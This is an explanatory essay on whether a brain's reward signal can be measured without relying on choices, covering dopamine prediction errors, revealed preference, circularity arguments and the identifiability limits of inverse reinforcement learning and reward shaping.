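# Can Neuroscience Identify a Brain's Reward Signal Independently of Choice?

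## What reward means and what measuring it without choices would require

In psychology and neuroscience, a reward is something an animal learns from, approaches or enjoys, such as food, water, a mate or, for people, money. Neuroscientists look for the brain activity behind these effects. Economists instead infer what an agent values from what it chooses, a method they call revealed preference. Since the 1990s, recordings from animals have found brain signals that resemble reward or the value of available options, especially in the cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine and in a part of the frontal cortex. Researchers disagree about what they can learn from these signals without also using the agent's choices. A signal would provide a second source of evidence about what the agent values, which might conflict with the evidence from its choices, only if researchers could interpret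 the signal without first matching it to those choices.

Reward is hard to measure partly because it has no sense organ. The neurophysiologist Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, contrasts it with vision, where receptors in the retina respond to light and researchers can use the physics of light to work out what the system detects. The brain, gut and liver do have receptors for glucose, fatty acids and the concentration of the blood, but these detect chemistry, and the same sugar can be worth a great deal to a hungry animal and nothing to a full one. Schultz concludes that rewards are defined by the behaviour they produce. Behaviour is therefore the natural place to start, and the question is how much of it a measurement could do without.

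### One drop of juice

A thirsty monkey is in a laboratory. A light comes on, a moment later a spout delivers a drop of juice, and the monkey drinks. At least five different things in this scene are called "the reward".

In the plainest sense, the reward is the juice itself. An experimenter can measure its volume and sugar content without observing the monkey, but neither measurement shows how much the monkey values the juice.

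In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from a numerical signal, reward (written r) is the number an agent receives at a given moment and learns from. A programmer specifies r in a program's code, where anyone can look it up, but a brain has no such code to consult, so there r means whatever plays the same role. Some philosophers have adopted this usage. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, something counts as a reward because it triggers a specific kind of learning, whether or not the agent made an effort to earn it.

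When the light comes on, the monkey has received nothing yet, so r is zero. But its situation has improved because juice is on the way, so the situation's value, written V, is higher. Value is the sum of the future reward expected from a situation, with later rewards counting for less.

V = expected (r now + γ × r one step later + γ² × r two steps later + …)

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a drop of juice two steps away counts for 0.81 of a drop now.

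Reward can also mean the pleasure of drinking. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, call the pleasure reaction "liking", in quotation marks because they think it can occur without conscious feeling. They measure it by facial and tongue movements. Sweet tastes make newborn babies, apes, monkeys and rats lick their lips or rhythmically stick out their tongues, and bitter tastes make them gape. Pleasure and r need not occur together. Schultz doubts that a monkey receiving hundreds of 0.1-millilitre drops of water in a morning feels a rush of pleasure at every one, though the monkey can still learn from each drop.

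The last component of reward is the pull towards the juice, which Berridge and colleagues call "wanting" or incentive salience. It draws an animal to a reward or to a cue that signals it, and it can attach so strongly to the cue that some rats sniff, nibble and bite a metal lever whose appearance signals food. This differs from everyday wanting, which involves a goal the person could state. Based on many animal experiments, Berridge and colleagues hold that "wanting" can also be separated from "liking" and from learned prediction.

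None of the five is utility in the economist's sense. Utility is a number assigned to each option so that the options an agent prefers get higher numbers. If the monkey regularly takes apple juice over water, apple juice has the higher utility, which implies nothing about pleasure, learning or dopamine. Subjective value is a looser term for what a good is worth to one agent, and researchers normally estimate it from choices as well. It is easy to confuse with V, which is a forecast of future r in a theory of learning.

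Psychologists use the word utility more broadly than economists do. *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) adopts a scheme from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that distinguishes four kinds. Decision utility is the worth of an outcome as shown by choosing and pursuing it, which is close to what economists mean. Experienced utility is how much the agent likes the outcome when it arrives, predicted utility is how much the agent expects to like it, and remembered utility is how good the agent remembers it being. In a well-informed, well-functioning agent, all four may be highest for the same option, which is why people usually need only one word for them in everyday speech.

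### Prediction errors and how they move

The dopamine account also depends on the gap between what an agent expected and what it got. This idea came from research on Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome that arrives whatever the animal does. Psychologists first assumed that it was enough for the cue and outcome to occur close together. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts the 1960s experiments in which Leon Kamin showed otherwise. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted the outcome, then presented a new cue alongside it. Although the outcome followed every time, the rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, because the old one already led them to expect the outcome.

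In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation in which learning is proportional to the outcome received minus the outcome predicted. Their model makes one prediction per trial and has no clock inside the trial. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto supplied one with temporal-difference learning, which corrects the value estimate at every moment. The rule has two lines:

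δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The reward prediction error δ (delta) is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the agent's new situation, minus the value of the one it left. The second line shifts the old estimate by a fraction α (alpha, the learning rate) of that error. As the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains, δ averages zero when the values are accurate. A positive δ means the agent had rated its earlier situation too low, and a negative δ means too high.

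Suppose the monkey's drop of juice has reward r = 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so we can fix the value of waiting for it at roughly zero. The trial ends with the juice, so the value of what follows is also zero. The error is then 0.9 × V(light) when the light comes on and 1 − V(light) when the juice arrives.

| Trial | V(light) at the start | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V(light) afterwards |
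|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 6 (no juice) | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.48 |

On trial 1 the light predicts nothing and the juice is a complete surprise. Half of the resulting error is added to the light's value, so on trial 2 the light produces an error of its own and the juice produces a smaller one. By trial 5 nearly all of the error has moved to the light. On trial 6 the experimenter withholds the juice, so r is 0 when the monkey expected almost 1. The error falls to −0.97, and the light's value drops by half. If the juice returned on trial 7, it would produce an error of 0.52. With a longer gap between light and juice, divided into many moments, the error moves back from the juice one moment at a time. The textbook cites a 2022 experiment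 by Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues that found a similar gradual backward shift in dopamine responses.

Kamin's result follows from the same arithmetic. If a new cue is added to the light after trial 5, the error when the juice arrives is only 0.03, so the new cue gains almost no predictive value.

The juice was worth 1 every time it arrived, but the error it produced fell from 1.00 to 0.06. Cells whose firing follows δ therefore don't measure r. In this example, δ equals r only on the first trial, when the monkey expected nothing. Whoever sets up the model also chooses the value of 1 rather than measuring it from the monkey, and the two equations don't determine whether a double drop should count as 2 or 1.5.

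### Where researchers look, and with what

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send their fibres forward, most heavily to the striatum, a deep region that includes the nucleus accumbens. The prediction-error theory mainly concerns phasic dopamine, the brief changes in firing or release lasting from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. A landmark 1997 paper reported that the firing of many of these neurons in monkeys follows δ closely, though Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to rework the theory substantially or to abandon it. According to the textbook, the connections from the cortex to the striatum store the value estimates, and dopamine adjusts them. In the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, the activity of many neurons varies with the value of the goods on offer.

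Fine electrodes record action potentials, the electrical pulses by which single neurons signal, and the newer Neuropixels probes do this for many neurons at once. Electrochemical methods track dopamine concentration where nerve fibres release it. Photometry tracks dopamine by measuring light from a sensor protein that brightens when dopamine binds to it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the usual method in people, tracks blood oxygen, which indirectly reflects the activity of very many cells. In optogenetics, researchers intervene by making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switching them on or off. Schultz cautions that such stimulation does not reproduce the natural signals, which occur in several connected structures at the same time.

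### Three demands in one phrase

To say that somebody has measured reward "independently of choice" can mean any of three things:

1. The agent makes no choice during the measurement.
2. No data about choices go into calibrating the measurement.
3. The measurement could show that a choice went against the agent's own reward.

Recording without a choice is the easy part, because Pavlovian conditioning doesn't require one. The monkey in the light-and-juice experiment had nothing to decide. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that didn't use juice either. Mice smelled one of two odours on each trial. After one odour, the researchers used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens on three trials in four. After the other, they did nothing. With training, dopamine release began to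 rise at the paired odour and dip when the expected stimulation was omitted, much as δ does in the table.

An electrode records a neuron's impulses per second, and converting those into amounts of reward requires a scale, which usually comes from choices. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes the standard method. A monkey chooses between a safe amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. The experimenter adjusts the safe amount until the monkey takes each option half the time, at which point the two have equal subjective value. Repeating this with other gambles yields a curve of utility against millilitres, often S-shaped in monkeys. The curve explains why a surprise of the same physical size, 0.15 millilitres more than the gamble's average, produces a larger dopamine response where the curve is steep than where it is flat. Millilitres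 alone would predict equal responses. But the curve came from choices, and Schultz writes that the dopamine coding of subjective value "is inferred from meaningful choices". Even if the monkey decides nothing during the recording, the result still depends on decisions it made at some other time.

Choice data can also enter earlier, when a researcher classifies certain cells as "value cells" because their firing follows the animal's preferences. It is possible to avoid using choice data at either stage. Campbell and colleagues did so by setting the strength of their stimulation to match a natural reward, an 8-microlitre drop of water. But their procedure did not measure how much a drop of water is worth to a mouse compared with sugar or with two drops.

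For anyone who wants a second source of evidence about reward, the most important property of a measure is that it can contradict a choice. This is also the hardest property to secure. Berridge and Aldridge describe two ways in which choosing can go wrong. A person may choose an outcome because they wrongly expect to like it, which Berridge and Aldridge call a rational mistake. Or a person may choose an outcome while correctly expecting not to like it. They call only the second irrational. Identifying either error requires a measure of liking, or of expected liking, that is independent of the choice. If "rewarding" simply means "what the agent chooses", no instrument can detect either error, because neither can occur.

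A scale built from choices could still show that some choices are mistakes. People once judged thermometers by whether they matched felt warmth, and now trust the thermometer over the hand. Similarly, a brain signal calibrated on a monkey's calm and consistent choices might show that a hasty choice was an error, though a sceptic could always reply that the calibration had drifted. A signal identified without choice data would not necessarily be able to contradict choices. If it tracked only how strongly the monkey was drawn to the juice, it would tend to match whatever the monkey chose, good or bad.

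Suppose a recorded brain signal is stronger for water than for juice, but the monkey keeps choosing juice. Either the monkey is choosing against its reward or the signal reflects something other than reward, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. To favour the recording over the choice, a researcher needs other evidence that the signal tracks reward, for instance that the animal learns faster from outcomes that produce a stronger signal.

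That reason would itself come from behaviour, which is legitimate because behaviour is a much wider category than choice. For economists, a choice selects between outcomes. A dog that salivates at a bell doesn't select anything, and neither does a pigeon that pecks at a lit key before food arrives, since the food comes whether it pecks or not. Licking in anticipation of juice, a baby's face at a taste of sugar and the gradual learning of a cue are also behaviour without choice. The distinction is clear enough to use, though some cases blur it, such as a monkey that clamps its mouth shut and so in a way turns the juice down. Independence from choice is therefore a weaker requirement than independence from all behaviour. The stronger requirement may be impossible to meet if Schultz is right that rewards are defined by the reactions they induce. Single recordings can come close to meeting it.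 Campbell and colleagues saw the dopamine signal change even in mice whose movements after the odour showed no detectable change.

Researchers disagree about how much such behaviour proves. Schultz thinks pleasure and desire are very difficult to measure objectively, and doubts that anyone knows what animals feel. Berridge and colleagues think facial reactions to taste may sometimes give more direct access to the brain's pleasure systems than a person's own report does.

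## Revealed preference and the charge of circularity

Early economists thought of utility as a quantity of feeling, and some wondered what kind of "hedonometer" could measure it. In 1871 William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and proposed estimating them from their effects. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) point out in *Neuroeconomics* that this made feelings redundant, since economists wanted to use them to predict behaviour but had no evidence of them except behaviour.

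In 1938 Paul Samuelson found a way to use the concept of utility without referring to feelings. According to *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008), he asked what rules people's choices must obey if they are maximising some utility that nobody can see. If there had been no such rules, he would have declared the idea empty, but there is one, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference.

### The Weak Axiom

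Under the Weak Axiom, someone who takes x and leaves y when both are available will never take y from any other menu that includes x. Suppose the thirsty monkey chooses juice over water, and the experimenter then adds milk as a third option. The monkey may take the juice or the milk, but if it takes the water, it breaks the rule, because the juice is still available. No fixed utilities could produce both choices, since the first requires juice to rank above water and the second requires the reverse.

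The same test works on shopping receipts. In week one, apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and a shopper spends $18 on eight apples and two oranges. The shopper could have afforded two apples and eight oranges, which would have cost $12. In week two, the prices swap, and the shopper spends $18 on two apples and eight oranges, although the first basket would now cost $12. The shopper has chosen each basket over the other, which violates the axiom.

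Checking each pair of options separately can miss an inconsistency. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, note that an agent could reliably choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No assignment of utilities fits these choices, even though the agent never reverses itself on any pair. Offering all three options at once exposes the problem. If the agent takes A, for example, it has passed over C, which it chooses over A when those are the only two options.

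This consistency requirement lets revealed preference avoid the most obvious charge of circularity. If our only evidence that the monkey prefers juice is that it took juice, the preference doesn't explain that choice. But as Camerer and colleagues stress, the claim that a fixed preference underlies all the monkey's choices can turn out to be false. Caplin and Dean list well-known cases in which such a claim is false, including choices that change with the wording of the options.

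If an agent passes the test, its choices reveal only how it ranks the options. If it prefers juice to water, utilities of 2 and 1 describe that preference as well as 200 and 1. Caplin and Dean observe that one can double all the utilities, add five to them or take their logarithms without losing any information. Suppose the monkey always prefers more juice to less. Utilities of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for one, two and three drops fit its choices, and so do 1, 2 and 4. Each extra drop adds less than the one before on the first scale and more on the second, so these choices can't show whether the monkey values each extra drop less than the last. Choices between gambles reveal more, and Schultz used them to draw a curve of utility against millilitres, but even that curve has an arbitrary zero point and unit.

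Neuroscientists usually look for value in a stronger sense. Hayden and Niv think most of their colleagues mean a single number that the brain attaches to each good, on a scale common to food, water, leisure and everything else. Samuelson's theory doesn't require such a number to exist. Economists typically hold that people choose *as if* they maximised utility, much as Milton Friedman's good billiards player plays as if he were an expert in geometry.

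### How the circle closes

The circularity returns when researchers turn this description of choices into a cause of them. In its simplest form the reasoning goes like this:

1. A monkey chooses between juice and water in varying amounts. The researcher finds the point at which it takes each equally often, say one drop of juice against three of water, and uses that exchange rate to give every offer a value.
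2. The researcher records neurons during these choices and picks out the ones whose firing rises with the value on offer.
3. The researcher calls them value neurons.
4. To explain why the monkey took the juice, the researcher says that its value neurons fired more for juice than for water.

The values in step 1 summarize the monkey's choices. Step 4 therefore explains the choices by citing neurons that the researcher selected because they matched those choices. Hayden and Niv argue that anything that influences choice will correlate with a value estimated this way. A neuron might pass step 2 because it tracks how closely the monkey attends to an offer, or how vigorously the monkey is about to reach for it.

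Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, gives a deliberately silly example of the same problem. A graduate student announces that checking whether grocery shoppers grab a carton of milk predicts whether they will buy it. The prediction is excellent but useless to an economist, who wants to know how purchases respond to things like prices and income.

The four steps can produce a real finding, that neurons in a particular region follow an animal's trade-offs, and a researcher can test it on choices left out of step 1. But success would show only that the neurons predict choice. An attention signal or a plan to move could do the same, so the result wouldn't justify calling the signal "value".

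Hayden and Niv also warn of a looser form of circularity. If the monkey suddenly switches to water, a researcher can always say that juice has lost value. Sometimes it has, because the monkey has had enough. But if every surprising choice counts as a change in value, value explains no more than a list of recent events and choices would. The Weak Axiom doesn't solve this problem, because two choices are inconsistent under it only if we assume that preferences didn't change between them.

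### Three views of what brain data can do for economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, avoid circularity by keeping the brain out of economics. They argue that economic models make no claims about physiology, so no physiological finding can refute them. The slides of a related talk, Pesendorfer's *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, illustrate this with two uses of "risk aversion". For a neuroscientist, it may mean a fear response that depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. For an economist, it means that a person's utility curve for wealth is concave, which is a fact about the gambles that person accepts. Econlib (2006) finds this part of the case sensible, and compares the opposite view to claiming that a study of cats has disproved a theorem about prime numbers.

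Gul and Pesendorfer allow that psychology can inspire a new economic theory. But they argue that if the theory predicts different choices from existing theory, economists can test it on choices, and the evidence that inspired it becomes irrelevant. In their view, a new theory that predicts the same choices adds nothing.

The fork works only if choice data can separate every pair of theories worth separating. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) gives a counterexample from finance. Stock returns are slightly predictable over long periods, which could be because investors' tolerance for risk changes or because their expectations are faulty. Prices alone can't separate these explanations because they reflect tastes and beliefs together, but a survey of investors' expectations might. If the survey also helped to predict prices, even an economist who cared only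 about prices would want it. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already relies on evidence of this kind, because some of its content can't be inferred from any choice procedure. These are good reasons not to rule out brain data in advance, but they don't show that brain data have been useful. Ten years after the essay, Noahpinion couldn't think of a clear success.

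Camerer and colleagues are far more hopeful. They think neuroscience has proved Jevons wrong and has begun to measure thoughts and feelings directly. In their view, treating people as if they maximised utility made sense only while the brain was a black box. They describe a modest programme that adds variables to existing models, such as the cues that set off a drug user's craving and raise demand. They also describe a radical programme that rebuilds the theory of choice around fast, automatic and emotional processes, which they think models of careful deliberation describe badly.

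Camerer and colleagues take one example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Brain scans show activity in the insula, a region that responds to pain and disgusting smells, when people receive low offers. Camerer and colleagues infer that rejecting a low offer is partly emotional. This reasoning isn't circular, because the insula's link to pain and disgust doesn't come from watching people turn down money. But it falls well short of measuring feeling directly, since a region that responds to pain may respond to many other things. The scan also doesn't show how many dollars the insult is worth to the player, and the obvious way to find out is to see which offers the player rejects.

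Bernheim takes a position between these two. He shares many of Gul and Pesendorfer's conceptual worries, but thinks brain data could help economists with specific problems. For instance, people whose employers offer retirement accounts save more, but this may be because patient people seek out those employers. If neuroscientists found a neural marker of patience, economists could use it to separate the effect of the accounts from that of patience.

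Brain data might also substitute for choices that people haven't been offered. Bernheim cites an experiment in which people's neural responses to a small set of items predicted which ones they later chose, even though they hadn't expected to choose. This meets the first demand on a choice-free measure, that the agent chooses nothing during the recording, but not the other two. The researchers need real choices to learn how to interpret the neural responses, and they judge each prediction by whether it matches the eventual choice, so they always treat a mismatch as an error in the prediction rather than in the choice.

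Bernheim is more sceptical that brain data could test the theory of utility maximisation itself. Some studies support what he calls neural maximization, the hypothesis that people always choose the option that produces the most activity in certain brain regions. This hypothesis is compatible with any pattern of choices, so it can hold even when utility maximisation fails. Suppose the monkey's neurons respond most to juice when the options are juice and water, and most to water once milk is added. If the monkey follows its neurons both times, it satisfies neural maximization but violates the Weak Axiom. Conversely, a shopper who eliminates products with a fixed checklist can satisfy the axiom without the brain assigning a value to anything.

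One could add a second condition, that the neural ranking of any two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Together, the two conditions imply the Weak Axiom. But a researcher who checks them by observing a set of choices could have checked the axiom on the same choices without recording neural activity. Bernheim thinks neuroscience could add something by showing that the brain's wiring guarantees that the response to each option always rises with a fixed underlying number. Consistency would then follow even for choices that nobody has observed. He left open whether anyone could show this.

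### The neuroeconomic relativity problem

Even a complete account of the wiring would not settle what the number represents. Hayden and Niv think this question may be impossible to answer, even in theory. They imagine a researcher who finds neurons whose firing tracks an animal's preferences perfectly, whatever changes those preferences. The neurons might encode the value that the brain uses to form a preference, or the preference itself.

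To find out whether neurons track value or preference, a researcher would need a case where the two differ. If they never measurably differ, the two hypotheses can't be distinguished. If they do, the researcher can no longer infer value from preference and needs another way to establish the value. Hayden and Niv see no such way. They call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem" because, as in Einstein's relativity, there is no external frame of reference.

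Experiments have made the second possibility more than hypothetical. Hayden and Niv cite work in which researchers changed people's preferences by methods that should not change what the goods are worth, such as repeatedly drawing attention to one of them. Suppose someone who was indifferent between crisps and pretzels usually takes the crisps after such training, and certain neurons now respond more to crisps. We could not tell from the choices and recordings whether the neurons reflect a preference that the training pushed away from value, or whether the training made crisps worth more to this person and the neurons reflect that value.

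Hayden and Niv propose a demanding test. Researchers could show an animal two stimuli together for the first time, each signalling 0.1 millilitres of juice, and compare the neural response with the response to one stimulus signalling 0.2. Matching responses would count against the idea that the neurons merely identify particular stimuli. They would not distinguish value from preference, because an animal that understood the offers would presumably be indifferent between the pair and the single stimulus. To distinguish value from preference, Hayden and Niv would also check that the responses stay the same when mere exposure to an option makes the animal prefer it. But this check assumes that exposure leaves value unchanged, which is what the two sides of the crisps example disagree about.

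### Letting imperfect measures correct one another

If the relativity argument ruled out every quantity that lacks an external standard, it would rule out temperature. Nobody could check the first thermometers against the true temperature, yet physicists improved them. In the 1840s Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed with one another at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely. This gave physicists a reason to trust air over mercury without already knowing the true temperature.

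A researcher could test the crisps case in a similar way, by checking whether the person works harder for crisps after the attention training, learns faster about a cue that predicts them, or shows more facial pleasure at the taste. If only the choices have changed, the training probably acted on the process of choosing. If the other measures have all changed too, it is more plausible that crisps are now worth more to this person. This partly answers the second half of the dilemma, since several measures together can count against a choice even though none of them defines the true value.

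But the method assumes that the measures share a common cause. Regnault's thermometers all responded to heat, whereas effort may reflect "wanting" and facial reactions "liking", which Berridge and colleagues think can separate. If so, the two measures could disagree without either being wrong. Hayden and Niv point out that different ways of eliciting preferences also give conflicting answers, as when people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them. If they are right, the conflicting answers don't scatter around a true value that averaging could recover.

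Agreement between measures can also mislead. Attention affects what people choose, how they learn and how strongly many neurons respond. If the training raised all three by increasing attention, the measures would seem to confirm one another even though they shared the same distortion. Measures can correct one another only to the extent that their errors have different causes, which researchers would have to establish case by case.

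### Defining reward by what it teaches

A more direct way to avoid the circularity is to stop defining reward by preference. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder starts from the observation that desires move people to act, dispose them to feel pleasure or displeasure, and make certain outcomes work as rewards in learning. Most philosophers have treated the link to action as essential, but Schroeder treats the link to reward as essential instead. On this theory, wanting something consists in having the thought or perception of it feed into the signal that drives a particular kind of learning. Schroeder identifies this signal in humans with the release of dopamine.

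Defining reward by its part in learning supplies the standard that Hayden and Niv think is missing. It then makes sense to say that someone chose the less rewarding option, and we can examine something other than the choice to check. Hayden and Niv themselves describe a type of learning system in which this could happen. It adjusts its tendency to take each action without storing what the action is worth. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the system may end up always taking the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. An observer who inferred value from its choices would rank the fourth action below the third and no higher than the first. But the reward the system learns from is the same for the third and fourth actions.

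People can behave in a similar way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv discuss, participants learned which of two options more often brought a reward and, separately, which of two others less often brought a punishment. Participants then chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair. They tended to choose the second, even though it had sometimes brought punishment and the first had sometimes brought a reward. According to Hayden and Niv, people had learned which option to favour within each pair and carried the habit over. This is good evidence that choices can go against the rewards people have received. But the experimenters knew which option was better because they had set the payoffs, and no one does that for a brain's own reward signal.

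An economist can object that the learning definition of reward changes the subject. Gul and Pesendorfer would presumably treat it like the amygdala-based notion of risk aversion, which they regard as a respectable idea from another discipline that neither confirms nor refutes anything about utility. Much of this objection applies to Schroeder's theory. If a smoker's learning signal responds strongly to cigarettes, the theory implies that the smoker wants them, but not that smoking is good for the smoker or that the smoker would endorse it on reflection. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that brain data can separate models of decision-making that fit the same choices, but that no measurement can determine which quantity should count as a person's welfare. Noahpinion argues, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that using choices as the standard of welfare is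 also a value judgement.

Another objection is that wanting seems possible without learning, since we can easily imagine someone whose brain can no longer learn from rewards but who still wants a glass of water. Schroeder's defenders can answer that science sometimes discovers what a thing is, as chemists did with water, and that imagining it otherwise proves little. This reply is fair if desire turns out to be a single natural kind with reward learning at its core. It is much weaker if wanting, liking and learning are separate systems that usually work together, because then there is no obvious reason to call the learning part "desire".

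The most practical difficulty is that the definition requires the reward r, while the dopamine signal seems to follow the prediction error δ, which shrinks as the monkey comes to expect its juice. To recover r, a researcher would have to correct for the monkey's expectations, which are no easier to observe than its rewards.

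## What choices and prediction errors can mathematically reveal about reward

Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the researcher starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), hoped it might help to find "the reward function being optimized by a natural system".

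*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps applied the method to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved its routes by 16–24%. Any reward that leads to the right routes is good enough for that purpose. But a neuroscientist who wants to know which reward a brain uses needs the reward to be identifiable, meaning that no other reward fits the data equally well.

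### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

One problem with Ng and Russell's method is that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. If nothing the monkey does earns any reward, drinking the juice and ignoring it are equally good. Many later methods exclude this answer by assuming that the agent makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. In the usual version, called softmax, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. An agent that values juice 2 units above water then chooses the juice about 88% of the time. An agent with zero reward would choose at random, so zero reward can't explain the choices of thirsty monkeys, which aren't random.

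If a monkey sometimes makes the mistake of taking one drop of juice when it could have had two, the frequency of the mistake indicates how much the second drop matters to it. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) warn in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such inferences depend heavily on the exact form of the noise in the choices. The source of the noise is also unclear. Economists usually attribute it to passing influences on utility that the researcher can't see, while computer scientists often model it as a built-in tendency to vary one's actions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the standard versions of these two models predict the same behaviour, so no record of actions could show which is right.

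Even if we know the form of the noise, many rewards still fit. One family of them comes from a trick for speeding up learning, in which programmers pay an agent extra for progress towards its goal. This can backfire if the agent finds a way to keep collecting the extra payments without reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of payment that avoids the problem. The programmer gives each situation a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), and every move earns an extra

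γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Potential works like height on a hill. The agent gets extra reward for climbing and loses reward for descending, so it gains nothing by walking in circles. Whatever behaviour was best without these changes to the reward is still best with them. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any other change to the reward might alter the best behaviour, except multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

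This technique, potential-based shaping, leaves choices unchanged because it lowers the value of every action available in a situation by the same amount, Φ(now), and choices depend only on the differences between those values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that, for a softmax agent, all rewards that produce the same behaviour differ only by this kind of shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond environments with a finite list of situations and actions. Collecting more data on the agent's behaviour in its environment doesn't help distinguish these rewards, because the results already assume perfect knowledge of that behaviour.

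All of this assumes that the agent pursues its reward, if imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because people have systematic biases. They divide an agent into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. For example, an agent that maximises a reward R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R. The monkey's reliable pursuit of juice is therefore also consistent with it hating juice and seeking out what it hates.

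Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The perverse account adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible one. Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one, such as a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless. The sensible account needs extra code to specify which actions are mistakes. The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. If the argument holds, we need some assumptions about the agent's reward or rationality that we can't get from observing its behaviour.

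Neuroscientists can reject the perverse account by defining reward through learning, in the spirit of Schroeder's theory. If juice makes the monkey more likely to repeat what it just did, then juice is a reward and not a punishment that the monkey pursues. This definition is a mild assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. It doesn't distinguish a shaped reward from the original, because both teach the agent the same behaviour.

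### Adding a perfect recording of prediction errors

Suppose a researcher can also record the prediction error δ at every moment, without noise and in the same units as reward. Real dopamine recordings fall well short of this, so it is a generous assumption. Brain A has reward r and values V. Brain B has a shaped reward, and its values are lower by the potential:

r′ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

V′ = V − Φ

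Brain B's prediction error is then

δ′ = r′ + γV′(next) − V′(now)

= r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now) + γV(next) − γΦ(next) − V(now) + Φ(now)

= r + γV(next) − V(now)

= δ

Every Φ cancels, so shaping leaves the error unchanged. Conversely, if two brains show the same error at every possible step, subtracting one formula from the other shows that their rewards differ by exactly a shaping term, where Φ is the difference between their values. A perfect recording of δ therefore narrows the reward down to one family of shaped rewards but can't determine which of them is the brain's.

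In this version of the monkey's light and juice example, γ = 0.9 and the value of waiting for the light is fixed at zero. The light has a potential of 0.5, and everything else has a potential of zero.

| | Brain A | Brain B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when the light comes on | 0 | 0.45 |
| Reward when the juice arrives | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward when the juice fails to arrive | 0 | −0.5 |
| Value of the light after training | 1 | 0.5 |
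| Error at the light after training | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Error at the juice after training | 0 | 0 |
| Error when the juice fails to arrive | −1 | −1 |

Brain B finds the light itself rewarding, gets half as much reward from the juice as Brain A does, and suffers a penalty when the juice doesn't come. These are very different accounts of what the monkey values, but after training they produce the same prediction errors. When the light comes on, the error is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in Brain A and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 in Brain B. When the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1 in Brain A and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 in Brain B.

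Letting the monkeys press a button just to see the light wouldn't separate the two brains, because the light without juice is worth nothing to either monkey. In Brain B, it brings a reward of 0.45 at once and a penalty of 0.5 a step later, which a discount of 0.9 reduces to 0.45, so the two cancel. Zhu states the general rule that if two models predict the same choices and the same neural signals for those choices, neural data can't separate them at any sample size.

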